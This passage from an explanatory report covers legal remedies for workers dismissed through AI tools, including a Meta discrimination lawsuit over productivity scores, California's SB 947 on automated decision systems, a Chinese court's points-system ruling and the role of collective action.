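| What could the employer have done instead? | Agreed new terms or a departure with her | Consulted her and looked for another post | It had no need to do anything |
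| What can she win? | About 12 months' pay, or her job back | Up to 26 weeks' pay, or her job back | Usually nothing |

At-will employment makes it less risky for employers to hire someone new, but it also leaves workers with little bargaining power when their employer decides to automate.

An American who loses a job to AI can still sue if the employer broke another law, for example by choosing whom to dismiss based on race, age or disability. Federal law also forbids employers from counting protected medical or family leave against an employee. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued on grounds of this kind. Meta had told them in May that it would lay them off, along with about 8,000 others (Barmann, 2026, *Group of Employees Sues Meta*). They say Meta used productivity scores from AI tools to decide whom to dismiss.

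Curl (2026) explains in *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* that people on leave allegedly got lower scores because the tools had less activity to measure. For example, if a tool counts completed tasks over 26 weeks, an employee who completes ten a week scores 260, while a colleague who works at the same speed but takes 12 weeks of medical leave scores 140. Dividing each score by the number of weeks worked would remove the difference. No court has yet decided whether Meta's tools worked this way.

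The employees asked Judge William Orrick to stop Meta from completing their dismissals. He refused within days because they could not show how Meta had used the tools, writing that "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He still saw "serious questions" in the case, Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*.

Those two positions are compatible because someone who wants an emergency order usually has to show harm that money could not repair later, and a court can award lost wages after a trial. That is probably why Orrick said he would look more closely at four plaintiffs with work visas, who may face irreparable harm, according to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*. A person who loses such a visa may have to leave the country. His ruling let Meta go ahead with all 26 dismissals, though he can reconsider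 it if more evidence of AI's role emerges, according to Free Press Journal's *'Cannot Stop Job Cuts'*. No later ruling was known in early December 2026.

Reuters' *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026) points to another obstacle, the arbitration agreements that the plaintiffs signed. These agreements prevent them from bringing a class action, which also makes their claims harder to prove. Suppose fair tools would have picked 320 people who had taken leave for dismissal, and Meta's picked 480. Each of the 480 would have only a one-in-three chance of having been dismissed because of the leave, so none could win alone on that evidence, as with the loan applicants whom a faulty program refused. In a class action over discrimination, once the plaintiffs have proved a pattern, a court can presume that each member was a victim unless the employer shows otherwise. Employees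 in separate arbitrations usually do not get that presumption.

### California's rule on software that picks people

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, deals with this use of software. Governor Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 951, and its requirements apply from 1 July 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it the first such law in the nation (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). The act covers employers of any size, and its definition of an automated decision system includes statistical software that only helps a manager decide.

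How much the Act requires depends on how heavily the employer relied on the software. This table follows the account in CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), except for the last row, which follows from the Act's limits:

| What the employer did | What SB 947 requires |
|---|---|
| Let software alone decide whom to dismiss | The Act forbids this |
| Relied mainly on the software's output | A person must corroborate the output from the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer must notify the worker |
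| Used the output as one factor among several | No corroboration or notice |
| Closed a whole team because AI had taken over its work | Nothing, because no software chose between people |

The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person checked the result. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them that the software used. This could give people like the Meta plaintiffs some of the evidence that Orrick found missing. For example, an employee who sees that the software counted 12 weeks of medical leave as 12 weeks without output has good initial evidence for a discrimination claim.

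But the employer decides for itself whether it relied "primarily" on the software, and a manager can say the score was only one consideration. The civil penalty is only $500, although the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement. A reviewer who spends a minute on each case could make the human check a formality, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did with insurance claims.

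A Chinese court reached a similar rule without a special statute. A restaurant company in Jiangsu province gave each worker 12 safety points a year, and its software started a dismissal whenever a worker's balance fell below zero. A waiter surnamed Zhang lost 12 points for out-of-date tofu skin and four for not washing his hands properly. The software issued three dismissal notices in five months. Managers withdrew the first two and acted on the third, though he had lost no more points since the second. According to 张 (2026), in *AI工作“搭子”来了，劳动保护规则如何更新？*, a court in Suzhou awarded him about 27,000 yuan because a points system cannot replace the employer's duty to check the facts and hear the worker's side.

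### From one worker to a workforce

Each of these workers won money only for themselves. Suppose a Chinese company replaces 100 designers like Wei and pays them only ordinary severance, leaving each owed another 35,000 yuan. If ten of them sue and win, the company pays 350,000 of the 3.5 million yuan it owes. A well-known ruling can also benefit workers who never sue. If the company expects more claims and offers all 100 an extra 15,000 yuan to leave without suing, it pays 1.5 million yuan. Jiang says that workers have become far more willing to sue since Zhou's case.

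Employers also learn from rulings how to dismiss workers lawfully. LVL80 could probably have dismissed its administrator lawfully if it had consulted him for a few weeks and properly considered him for the vacancy. For a large Australian employer such as Qantas, which plans to cut 850 jobs as it uses more AI, proper consultation is a small burden. It gives staff time to look for work and a chance of another post, but it may not save any jobs.

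Collective action can win workers more than individual claims, and sooner. When Commonwealth Bank tried to replace 45 staff with a voice bot, their union got the cuts reversed within weeks, while the LVL80 employee waited about a year for six weeks' pay. In the United States, private arbitration makes it hard for one worker's win to help another. Christine Webber, an employment lawyer, told Reuters that a worker who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates has "no way of sharing that information with other employees". The federal agency that enforces job discrimination law can sue in court for all of them because it never signed the arbitration agreements.

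None of this helps people whom employers never hire, and they account for most of the decline in employment among young workers in the American payroll data. A graduate who would once have applied for a job like Zhou's has no contract for a court to enforce. Liu Qingfeng, a technology company founder and member of China's national legislature, has proposed government insurance against AI unemployment. It could pay displaced workers without a lawsuit but, like wage insurance, might leave out graduates who have never had a job.
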